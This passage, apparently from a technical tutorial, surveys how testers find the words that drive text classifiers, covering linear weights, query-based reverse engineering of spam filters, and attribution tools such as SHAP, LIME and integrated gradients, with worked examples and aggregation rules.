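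The tester can remove the ambiguity by centring the weights, which means subtracting a word's average weight across labels from each of its weights. The average is 0.5 before the shift and 3.5 after it, so the centred weights are 1.5, 0 and −1.5 both times. Comparing two labels also works, since the weight for `balance` minus the weight for `transfer` is 1.5 in both versions. A softmax model trained with a penalty on squared weights is already centred, because centring gives the smallest sum of squares among the shifted versions that make the same predictions. One-vs-rest classifiers don't have this ambiguity, since each compares its own score with zero.

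### Forbidding the top words

*Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity* (Larson, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used SVM weights to make crowd workers write more varied chatbot questions. Workers first paraphrased a set of questions freely. The researchers then trained a linear SVM on word counts from everything collected so far. Among words that met a minimum frequency of 5, they took the highest-weighted ones for each intent and forbade workers to use them in the next round. A filter rejected any paraphrase that contained a forbidden word.

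For a banking bot's `balance` intent, the second round banned "balance", "have" and "in", and workers switched to wordings such as "what is the sum total of my money". The third round also banned "dollars", "quantity" and "amount", and one worker wrote "what is the value of my bank account". "Have" and "in" could appear in almost any question, so a tester still has to look through an SVM's keywords by hand.

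In the first of two experiments, workers rewrote samples of test questions from five datasets over four rounds. The first round had no forbidden words, and each later round forbade two more per intent. The researchers checked the meaning of the paraphrases by hand, then gave them to BERT models trained on the original data. The table shows the models' accuracy and the number of distinct words in the paraphrases. "Facebook" is a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant.

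| Dataset | Accuracy, no forbidden words | Two | Four | Six | Distinct words, none forbidden | Distinct words, six forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 88.2% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 51.0% | 559 | 668 |
| Snips | 96.9% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 1,341 | 1,495 |
| CLINC150 | 93.7% | 80.4% | 73.8% | 74.5% | 946 | 1,345 |
| Facebook | 77.4% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 808 | 977 |
| HWU64 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 76.5% | 409 | 432 |

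With two forbidden words, BERT's score fell 33 points on ATIS but only 2 on Snips. Some of the drop may come from odd wording rather than the missing keywords. One worker, barred from writing "tires" and "change", asked "when do i need new shoes on my car?" Larson and colleagues thought two forbidden words might be enough, because the paraphrases sometimes became stranger as the list grew. They had no comparison group with randomly chosen forbidden words, which would have separated the two effects.

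The second experiment built training data from scratch for 10 banking intents in three rounds. The second and third rounds each added three forbidden words per intent. BERT trained on unrestricted paraphrases scored 99.3% on unrestricted questions and 83.6% on restricted ones. Training on the restricted data raised the score on restricted questions to 97.6% and left the score on unrestricted ones almost unchanged at 99.0%. The best training set overall was the same size and mixed unrestricted paraphrases, restricted paraphrases, and paraphrases of unusual earlier questions. BERT trained on this mixture scored 98.5% on a similarly mixed test set.

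Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, repeated the banking exercise with ChatGPT in place of the workers. Forbidding words increased the vocabulary of its paraphrases from 1,218 words to 1,656. But ChatGPT still used a forbidden word in 167 of 1,950 paraphrases when given three to avoid, and in 331 of 1,950 when given six, so testers who ask a language model to avoid certain words should check its output for them.

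Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) later made the missing comparison in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, but only for variety of wording. They told language models to avoid either the SVM's top three words or three random words. Avoiding the SVM's words produced the larger vocabulary in 19 of 30 cases and the smaller one in 3. Classifiers trained on data collected with the SVM's words were not consistently more accurate than those trained on ordinary paraphrases.

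Forbidding a word, like removing it, tests whether the word is necessary for the prediction, not whether it is sufficient. The drops in the table show that BERT often did worse without the SVM's words. This makes those words good candidates for building test inputs, but it does not show that they would work.

### When the tester sees only verdicts

Sometimes the tester has neither the weights nor the training data and can only submit texts and see their labels. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied this situation for spam filters and called it adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can ask the filter about any other. Each change to the ideal spam message carries a penalty. The attacker aims to find an accepted message whose penalty is close to the minimum, using a number of queries that grows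 polynomially with the number of features, and doesn't need to recover every weight to do so.

If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can recover the weights. As in the search for innocent words, the attacker changes one message into the other step by step until the classifier's decision changes. The last feature changed has a non-zero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the message is barely accepted, then changes each of the other features until the decision changes again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight.

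When a word can only be present or absent, such fine adjustments are impossible. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can change the verdict is then NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. But they also found a method that avoids this problem for attackers who only want to change as few words as possible. The attacker starts with the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal spam. The attacker then undoes a difference, or replaces two with a single new one, whenever the resulting message would still get through. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

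Lowd and Meek ran the method 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using the same Hotmail data as in their work on padding spam with innocent words. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could use only the words on one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Maximum queries |
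|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

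The number of changes was within 17% of the minimum in more than half of the runs, and never more than 50% above it. A list of 1,000 random words did about as well as a list of common ones, since the queries identify the useful words in either list. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict.

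The task takes far fewer queries with access to confidence scores. For a two-label logistic regression, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals the linear score, so adding one word to a text and subtracting the old value from the new gives that word's contribution. About 1,000 queries would cover 1,000 words. With a neural classifier, the difference depends on the rest of the text, so one measurement per word is not enough.

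### A reviewer's guesses and a model's weights

Another way to find keywords is to ask an expert. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) provides a comparison from the review of US government documents. Agencies may withhold passages that record internal advice given before a decision, and the task was to find such paragraphs in White House files from the 1990s. Before labelling anything, a lawyer with expertise in the field chose 12 keywords, including "recommendation", "proposal", "suggest", "frank" and "candid". Baron and colleagues later trained a logistic regression on the same lawyer's labels.

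The lawyer's list and the model's 20 highest-weighted words had one word in common, "option". The model's list also included "options", "counter", "doj", "authority", "accreditation" and "vouchers". The model was much better at the task. On one official's files, its F1 score (which combines the share of relevant paragraphs found with the share of flagged paragraphs that are relevant) was 70.3, compared with 39.9 for a search on the lawyer's keywords.

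Words like "vouchers" and "accreditation" belong to the subjects this official handled. When Baron and colleagues tested the model on another official's files, its score fell to 53.4, while the keyword search scored 44.9. So the lawyer's words were a poor guess at what the model had learned from one set of files, which is what a tester needs to know, though they may describe advice no less accurately than the model's words do. The top-20 list comes from a single training run, so a few of its words might change in another.

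### When the keywords carry over to a transformer

BERT is a transformer, a neural network in which each token's representation depends on the tokens around it, so it has no fixed weight per word. The stand-in's keywords may therefore not be the ones BERT relies on.

The banking data from the forbidden-word experiments gives some reason to expect overlap. Larson and colleagues trained an SVM and BERT on the unrestricted paraphrases and tested both on the restricted ones. The SVM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 58.9%, and BERT's from 99.3% to 83.6%. Removing the SVM's most heavily weighted words hurt BERT too, but less than half as much. BERT's pretraining on large amounts of other text probably helped it recognise some of the replacements.

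In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared models word by word and found much less agreement. They trained linear SVMs, a tree-based model and two kinds of neural network, including BERT, to classify the sentiment of reviews and detect fake ones, then listed each model's most important words in each text. The SVM's lists were closer to those of the tree-based model than to those of the neural networks, whichever method they used to measure importance. For one restaurant review, the words with the SVM's ten largest weights and those with BERT's ten highest attention weights had only "quick" in common. With LIME, which estimates each word's influence by removing words and observing the predictions, the two lists shared "and", "fresh" and "favorite".

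Some of this disagreement comes from the measurements, since researchers dispute whether attention values show what a network relies on. The models generally agreed more when the important words were chosen with LIME, which uses only predictions. But two models that gave a text the same label did not always agree more on its important words than two that gave it different labels. A stand-in that matches the target classifier's accuracy can therefore still produce the wrong keywords.

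Agreement tended to be higher on shorter texts, which is encouraging for chatbot questions. The stand-in should also be most useful when the target classifier learned its labels from the same examples. A language model that works from written descriptions of the intents has not been given those examples, so their accidental patterns are less likely to affect it. A stand-in also can't be used to find words missing from its training data. For example, "cheque" gets no weight if every customer in the data wrote "check", although a transformer may treat the two alike.

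A tester who can query the target classifier can also train the stand-in on the target's predictions, including its mistakes, instead of the original labels. If the target wrongly assigns several questions containing "team" to sport, the stand-in is then more likely to give "team" a high weight for sport.

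## How do explanation tools score the words in a single text?

A tester who can query the target classifier can run explanation tools on it directly instead of relying on a stand-in. For one text and one label, these tools give each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributes to that prediction. Most of them change the text and record how the label's probability changes. They differ in which changes they make, and this matters most when two words in the text give the classifier the same evidence.

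A classifier gave the question "How do I balance on the river bank?" the intent `balance` with confidence 0.94. In the example below, the other figures are invented, and six of the eight words have no effect.

| Words present | Probability of `balance` |
|---|---|
| "balance" and "bank" | 0.94 |
| "balance" only | 0.90 |
| "bank" only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Either word is nearly enough by itself, so the second adds little once the first is there.

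### Deletion scores

The simplest tool removes one word at a time. A word's deletion score is the label's probability for the full text minus its probability for the text without the word. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 queries and requires only the classifier's output scores.

TextFooler, a program from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), replaces words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. It uses deletion scores to choose which words to replace first. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. For example, if deleting a word lowers the probability of `balance` from 0.94 to 0.30 and raises that of `transfer` from 0.03 to 0.60, the word scores 0.64 + 0.57 = 1.21. TextFooler then drops stop words from the ranking because replacing them tends to break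 the grammar.

In the river-bank question, "balance" has a deletion score of 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09 and "bank" has 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04. These scores make both words look unimportant, but deleting them together lowers the probability by 0.89, because either word is enough to keep it high when the other is missing. If each word alone had kept the probability at 0.94, both scores would be zero.

The opposite error occurs when two words affect the prediction only when both are present. If the probability were 0.94 with both words and 0.05 with one or neither, each word would score 0.89, and the scores would add up to twice the actual effect.

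Deleting a word tests only whether it is necessary given the other words in the text. The amount it adds when its partner is absent is better evidence of whether it is sufficient. That amount is 0.85 for "balance" and 0.80 for "bank".

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words. Start with both words missing and put them back one at a time. If "balance" goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, which is 0.85. If it goes in second, it adds only 0.09. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

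$$\frac{0.85 + 0.09}{2} = 0.47, \qquad \frac{0.80 + 0.04}{2} = 0.42.$$

The second calculation is for "bank". The two values add up to 0.89, the full effect of having both words. For M words, the value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other words, $|S|$ is the number of words in the set, and $f(S)$ is the label's probability when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

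Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the tool SHAP on this formula. They showed that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, absent words score zero, and if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall. For a linear classifier with independent features, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in this text and its average value, so ranking words by SHAP value is close to the weight-times-value ranking used for linear models.

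The drawback is the number of queries, because M words have $2^M$ subsets. Twenty words would require about a million queries. But chatbot questions are short, and a tester can run all 256 subsets of the eight words in the river-bank question.

For longer texts, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results. It weights a subset of $k$ words by

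$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M - k)}.$$

In an eight-word text, a subset of seven words gets a weight of 0.125, a subset of four gets 0.00625, and a single word gets 0.125. Single-word texts therefore count as much as texts missing one word, and it is the single-word texts that reveal overlapping words.

When some words are missing, SHAP in principle averages the prediction over all the texts that contain the remaining words. In practice, tools for text usually delete the missing words or replace them with a blank.

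### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also fits a linear model, but only to shortened versions of the one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation as the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the target classifier's probability for a shortened text $z$, and $g(z')$ is the linear model's estimate from the list $z'$ of words still present. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for texts closer to the original $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation simple, for example by allowing at most K words. LIME explains one label at a time.

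Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does:

1. It picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks the words at random and removes every occurrence of each.
2. It runs the target classifier on the shortened text and records the label's probability.
3. It gives the shortened text a weight that depends only on the share of words deleted. If $s$ of $d$ distinct words are gone, the weight is $\exp\big(-(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d})^2 / 2\nu^2\big)$, where the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25 by default.
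4. After 5,000 such texts, it fits a linear model by weighted least squares, with a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the words' scores.

For a text with eight distinct words, LIME gives a shortened version a weight of 0.97 if one word is deleted, 0.50 if four are deleted and 0.04 if seven are deleted. For the river-bank question, with unlimited samples and no penalty, it scores "balance" at 0.35, "bank" at 0.30 and each of the other words at about 0.01. LIME detects the overlap between "balance" and "bank" because many of its shortened texts lack both words.

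The size of the scores depends on the bandwidth. A very wide bandwidth, which weights all the shortened texts equally, gives scores of 0.48 and 0.43, almost the same as the Shapley values. A very narrow one gives 0.12 and 0.07, not far from the deletion scores. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their reviews, the score for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive at bandwidths above 0.2.

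LIME has revealed accidental keywords of the kind testers look for. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

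### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the label's probability changes as the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Computing it requires access to the inside of the network, but one backward pass through it gives the gradients for every word.

Gradients at the finished text share the weakness of deletion scores. To see this, let $b$ and $k$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "balance" and "bank", and suppose the probability between the four known points is

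$$p = 0.05 + 0.85\,b + 0.80\,k - 0.76\,bk.$$

When both words are fully present, the gradient is 0.85 − 0.76 = 0.09 for "balance" and 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 for "bank", the same as their deletion scores. The probability is already near its maximum, so small changes to either word barely affect it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed collecting the gradients all the way from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the actual text. The score for input number $i$ is

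$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the label's probability, $x$ is the text as numbers and $x'$ is the baseline. For text, they recommend a baseline of all zeros. Adding up the scores of all the numbers that represent a word gives the word's score. In the example, the gradient for "balance" falls steadily from 0.85 at the baseline to 0.09 at the full text, so its average is 0.47. For "bank" it is 0.42.

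These match the Shapley values because the invented formula is simple. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. The output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole change in the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

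Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The scores should add up to the difference between the predictions for the text and the baseline, so a tester can check whether the software used enough gradient calculations.

In a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question requires, integrated gradients picked out sensible triggers such as "how many" for numbers, but also "charles" for yes-or-no questions. Like "keith" in the newsgroup posts, "charles" is a promising keyword for a test input.

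Proofs that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties are weaker support for the method than they may seem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes in advance what kind of method is allowed and what path the inputs take from the baseline. Also, neither the zero baseline nor the points between it and the real text are texts that anyone could type.

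### Attention weights, and whether they explain anything

Attention weights are the cheapest scores of all, because the classifier computes them anyway. In a transformer, each token's representation is updated with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weight on token $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $q$ is a vector for the token being updated, $k_t$ is a vector for token $t$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. This is softmax again, applied to tokens instead of labels. Classifiers such as BERT usually predict the label from a marker token at the start of the text, so that token's attention to the other words is the natural place to look. A common version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, so the tester also has to decide how to combine 144 rankings.

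An attention weight measures how much of a token's vector enters the average, but not how that vector affects the label, so it can't distinguish words that favour a label from words that count against it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) give an example from a review in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Every tool they tried rated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and a gradient-based method showed that the word counted against a positive verdict. Only attention ranked "popular" first.

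Jain and Wallace (2019) began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer and ran two tests. One measured the correlation between the rankings of words by attention and by deletion score, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Across seven text classification tasks, the average correlation for each class was between 0.05 and 0.44. Correlations between attention and gradients were similarly modest.

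In their other test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the network's attention was on "waste". They found weights that moved the attention to words such as "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

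Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had found alternative attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A prediction can also have several adequate explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first. And on two news tasks, fixing all the attention weights at the same value barely affected performance, so those tasks provide little evidence about whether attention explains predictions.

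Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the trained attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with these weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the originals. The trained weights therefore contain some information about which words matter.

But they found the correlation results convincing, and those matter more to a tester, who wants to know what happens to the label when a word is added or removed. Attention was a weak guide to that. The evidence against attention is somewhat weaker than it looks, since deletion scores miss overlapping words and are an imperfect yardstick. Still, deletion scores and gradients agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained classifiers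 and similarly concluded that attention predicts importance, but noisily.

Those experiments used mostly older networks. For transformers, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared explanations of sentiment predictions and found that attention combined across layers often gave high scores to stop words, punctuation and the marker token, while integrated gradients gave high scores to words such as "wonderful". This comparison relied on inspecting examples, and a word that looks irrelevant to a person may still affect the classifier. Even so, it is hard to write a test input around punctuation.

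The next table sets the tools side by side for the river-bank question. The scores for integrated gradients assume the simple formula above.

| Tool | Access needed | Runs of the classifier | "balance" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | Label probabilities | 9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Exact Shapley values | Label probabilities | 256 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIME, default settings | Label probabilities | 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
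| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300, each with a gradient | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Attention weights | Internal weights | 1 | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |

### How stable are LIME's scores?

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and calculated those values. The values are sensible for simple classifiers. If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, that word scores 1 and all others score 0. For a linear classifier and a wide bandwidth, a word's score is about 1.36 times its weight times its TF-IDF value in the text.

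Their guarantee on the number of samples LIME needs is much less useful. The required number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. It also contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which exceeds $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth. This is a worst-case bound, and LIME needs far fewer samples in practice. In 100 runs with the usual 5,000 samples, on reviews with about 30 distinct words, the scores clustered around the predicted values.

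In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested LIME on BERT and two related neural classifiers, with texts of three typical lengths. They varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 samples, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to the highest-ranked words. The average similarity was 82% for the shortest texts, 84% for the medium ones and 71.5% for film reviews, the longest. Small changes in the number of samples changed the explanations most when that number was low, below about 4,000 for the reviews.

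They then reran LIME, changing only the random deletions. Finally, they tried to change the explanation by replacing a few less important words with similar ones, without changing the predicted label or removing the top words from the text. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top, as a range across the three models.

| Texts | Average tokens | Top words compared | Kept after a plain rerun | Kept after rewording |
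|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias dataset | 11 | 2 | 87–93% | 71–78% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 3 | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 5 | 82–83% | 72–75% |

So on short texts, about one in ten top-two places went to a different word by chance alone. The rows are not strictly comparable because they differ in both the number of top words and the number of samples. The figures also measure degrees of change, not success rates. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) criticises the earlier work for not clearly defining success.

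LIME's explanations are also unstable on tabular data. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one case from a table of breast cancer data, with 1,000 samples per run. Only three features were in the top five every time. The paper proposes adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found that uncertainty also comes from the choice of how close the samples are to the original, and that some predictions are harder to explain than others even when the classifier is accurate.

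*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) argues instead that LIME is relatively stable. It reports a simulation in which the equations that LIME solves did not greatly magnify small errors. This supports the stability of the fitting step but does not address the variation between random samples.

For chatbot questions, the tester can remove the randomness by running every subset of the words once and fitting the linear model to all of them. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 subsets, fewer than LIME's usual 5,000 samples. The tester still has to choose the bandwidth, and the scores can still change when the customer's wording does.

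### Broken text and fluent rewrites

A more basic objection to deleting words is that the target classifier learned from sentences people wrote, so its behaviour on fragments may not carry over to real questions. Without its two keywords, the river-bank question becomes "How do I on the river?", and LIME deletes more than half of the words on average. A fall in probability could mean that the deleted word mattered or just that the remaining text is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about images with altered pixels, and suspected that the same problem would affect Shapley values.

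*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the text instead of deleting words. The method chooses which words to keep, and a language model fills the gaps to make a fluent sentence. To replace "bank", for instance, the model might write "How do I balance on the river wall?" Each choice of words to keep yields exactly one rewrite.

Half of the 20 rewrites per text should keep the predicted label, and the other half should push the prediction towards a different one. The instructions for the second half rule out synonyms of important words, because a language model asked to replace "terrible" might otherwise choose "poor". The method then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but measures how close each rewrite is to the original by meaning as well as wording.

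Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. People had marked the words that justified each label. The table shows how well each tool ranked the marked words above the rest, where 1 is perfect and random scores would get about 0.5.

| Tool | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
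| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM performed best on all three datasets. LLiMe, an earlier method that uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text, did much worse. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change many things at once, which prevents the linear model from isolating the effect of each change.

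LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients is less secure. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-ranked words are marked ones, integrated gradients was ahead for film reviews (0.483 to 0.425) and marginally for toxic posts (0.491 to 0.485). The rewrites behind the table's results were written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 instead, LIME-LLM's scores on the first measure fell to 0.578 on film reviews and 0.550 on toxic posts, below integrated gradients on both.

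Plain LIME scored 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences, which means that it tended to rank the marked words below the others. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken text provides no signal, but a tool with no signal should score about 0.5, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The measure itself is a bigger problem for a tester, because it scores tools on how well they agree with people about which words justify a label, and the most useful keywords may be ones that no person would mark. A tool that correctly reported a classifier's reliance on "Posting" or "charles" would lose points. LIME-LLM may also be biased against such words, because it gives priority to masking words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and relies on a language model to predict what would change the label.

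Fluent rewrites also take longer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method made one call per text, averaging 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens, and took 58 minutes for the 150 texts, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours. Ribeiro and colleagues' original LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction using 5,000 samples, although their classifier was a set of decision trees and a transformer would be slower.

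To reduce the number of rewrites, a tester could first score every word by deletion, then use rewrites to test only the few highest-scoring words. The deletions should include pairs or larger groups of words, as in Shapley values and LIME, because deleting one word at a time can miss words whose effects overlap.

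## How do scores from single texts become a keyword list for a whole label?

An explanation tool can only score words in an existing text, so a tester who wants influential words for a new question has to get them from other texts. The tester runs the tool on many texts that the target classifier assigns to one label, such as `balance`, and combines each word's scores across them. Ranking the words by combined score gives a class-level keyword list, which the tester can use to write any number of test inputs.

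Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) note in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools compute a feature's overall score by averaging the absolute values of its individual scores, although the underlying methods were meant for single predictions. A tester should keep the plus and minus signs. If "transfer" scores −0.4 in questions the classifier assigns to `balance`, it counts against that label, but its absolute value would put it near the top of the list.

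### Four ways to combine the scores

Let $s_{w,d}$ be the attribution score of word $w$ in text $d$, and let $n_w$ be the number of the label's texts that contain the word. The two simplest rules are

$$\text{sum}(w) = \sum_{d} s_{w,d}, \qquad \text{mean}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{d} s_{w,d}.$$

A third rule takes the mean but drops words that occur in too few texts. A fourth uses the scores only to rank the words in each text, then takes the share of a word's $n_w$ texts in which it ranks among the top $k$.

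The next table applies these rules to 100 invented questions that a classifier assigns to `balance`.

| Word | Questions containing it | Sum | Mean | Mean, minimum 5 questions | Share in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "balance" | 40 | 12.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 90% |
| "the" | 90 | 3.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 10% |
| "funds" | 8 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% |
| "much" | 30 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 20% |
| "Geneva" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Dropped | 100% |

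The sum ranks "the" above "funds" because 90 tiny scores add up to more than eight larger ones. The mean ranks "Geneva" first based on a single question. A minimum count removes "Geneva" and leaves "funds" ahead of "balance", but that lead could come from just two questions if "funds" scored 0.95 in those and 0.15 in the other six. The top-2 share gives those two questions no extra weight, so in that case it ranks "balance" well ahead of "funds". It still needs a minimum count to exclude "Geneva".

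The top-k share also depends on the denominator. Dividing by all 100 questions again favours common words, giving 36% for "balance", 9% for "the" and 4% for "funds".

One argument for using ranks is that scores from different texts are not strictly comparable. The size of a LIME score, for example, depends partly on how many words the text has and how confident the classifier is. But ranking selects k words from every question even if none of them matters much, which is a problem in short texts. In a four-word question, any word has an even chance of reaching the top 2 by chance alone. For chatbot questions, k should therefore be small.

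### How much the choice of rule matters

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) made an early comparison of rules for combining LIME scores in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They used two neural networks, one that sorted sentences from reviews into positive and negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 groups. For each rule, they removed the highest-ranked words from every text, one after another, and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell.

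The rule that Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed along with LIME, the square root of the summed absolute scores, did only slightly better than removing words at random. The mean did clearly better on both tasks. So did a third rule, which multiplies the square-root score by

$$1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}},$$

where $H_w$ is the entropy of the word's importance across labels, a measure of how evenly it is spread, and $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. With three labels and words at both extremes, a word that matters for only one label keeps its full score. One that matters equally for two keeps about 37%, and one that matters equally for all three keeps nothing.

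The mean was slightly better with two labels, and the entropy rule was better with 20. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest this is because they averaged over all the texts, so the average score of a word that was important for one newsgroup fell whenever the word appeared in another. Averaging only over one label's texts avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether the word is equally important for another label.

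*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compared similar rules using anchors. A word is an anchor for a text if the classifier's label very probably stays the same when a language model keeps that word and replaces other words at random. A tester wants to know whether a word is sufficient for the prediction, and anchors test this more directly than deletion scores do.

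Their word lists show the same biases as the invented table. For toy reviews labelled as not spam, the square root of the number of times a word was an anchor gave a top ten that included "it", "the", "to" and "was". The share of a word's occurrences in which it was an anchor gave "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". Mor and colleagues proposed a compromise that, with their settings, comes to

$$2 \times \frac{A^+_w}{\sum_v A^+_v} - \frac{A^-_w}{\sum_v A^-_v}.$$

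Here $A^+_w$ counts the word's occurrences as an anchor, $A^-_w$ counts its other occurrences, and the sums run over all words. A common word such as "the" scores lower because it makes up a large share of the non-anchors. The new list still included "not", "but" and "it", and it added words such as "waste" and "price". In a set of tweets about the pandemic, "corona" ranked in the top 20 under the square-root rule and about 750th under the new one.

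In this study the mean did worst, and the square-root rule did about as well as the compromise. The result probably differs from the earlier one because the two studies removed words differently. Van der Linden and colleagues removed some words from every text. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 words on the list, so if each of those words occurs only once, almost every text stays unchanged. Their test therefore favours frequent words, and it doesn't measure what would happen if a tester inserted "mouths" into a new text.

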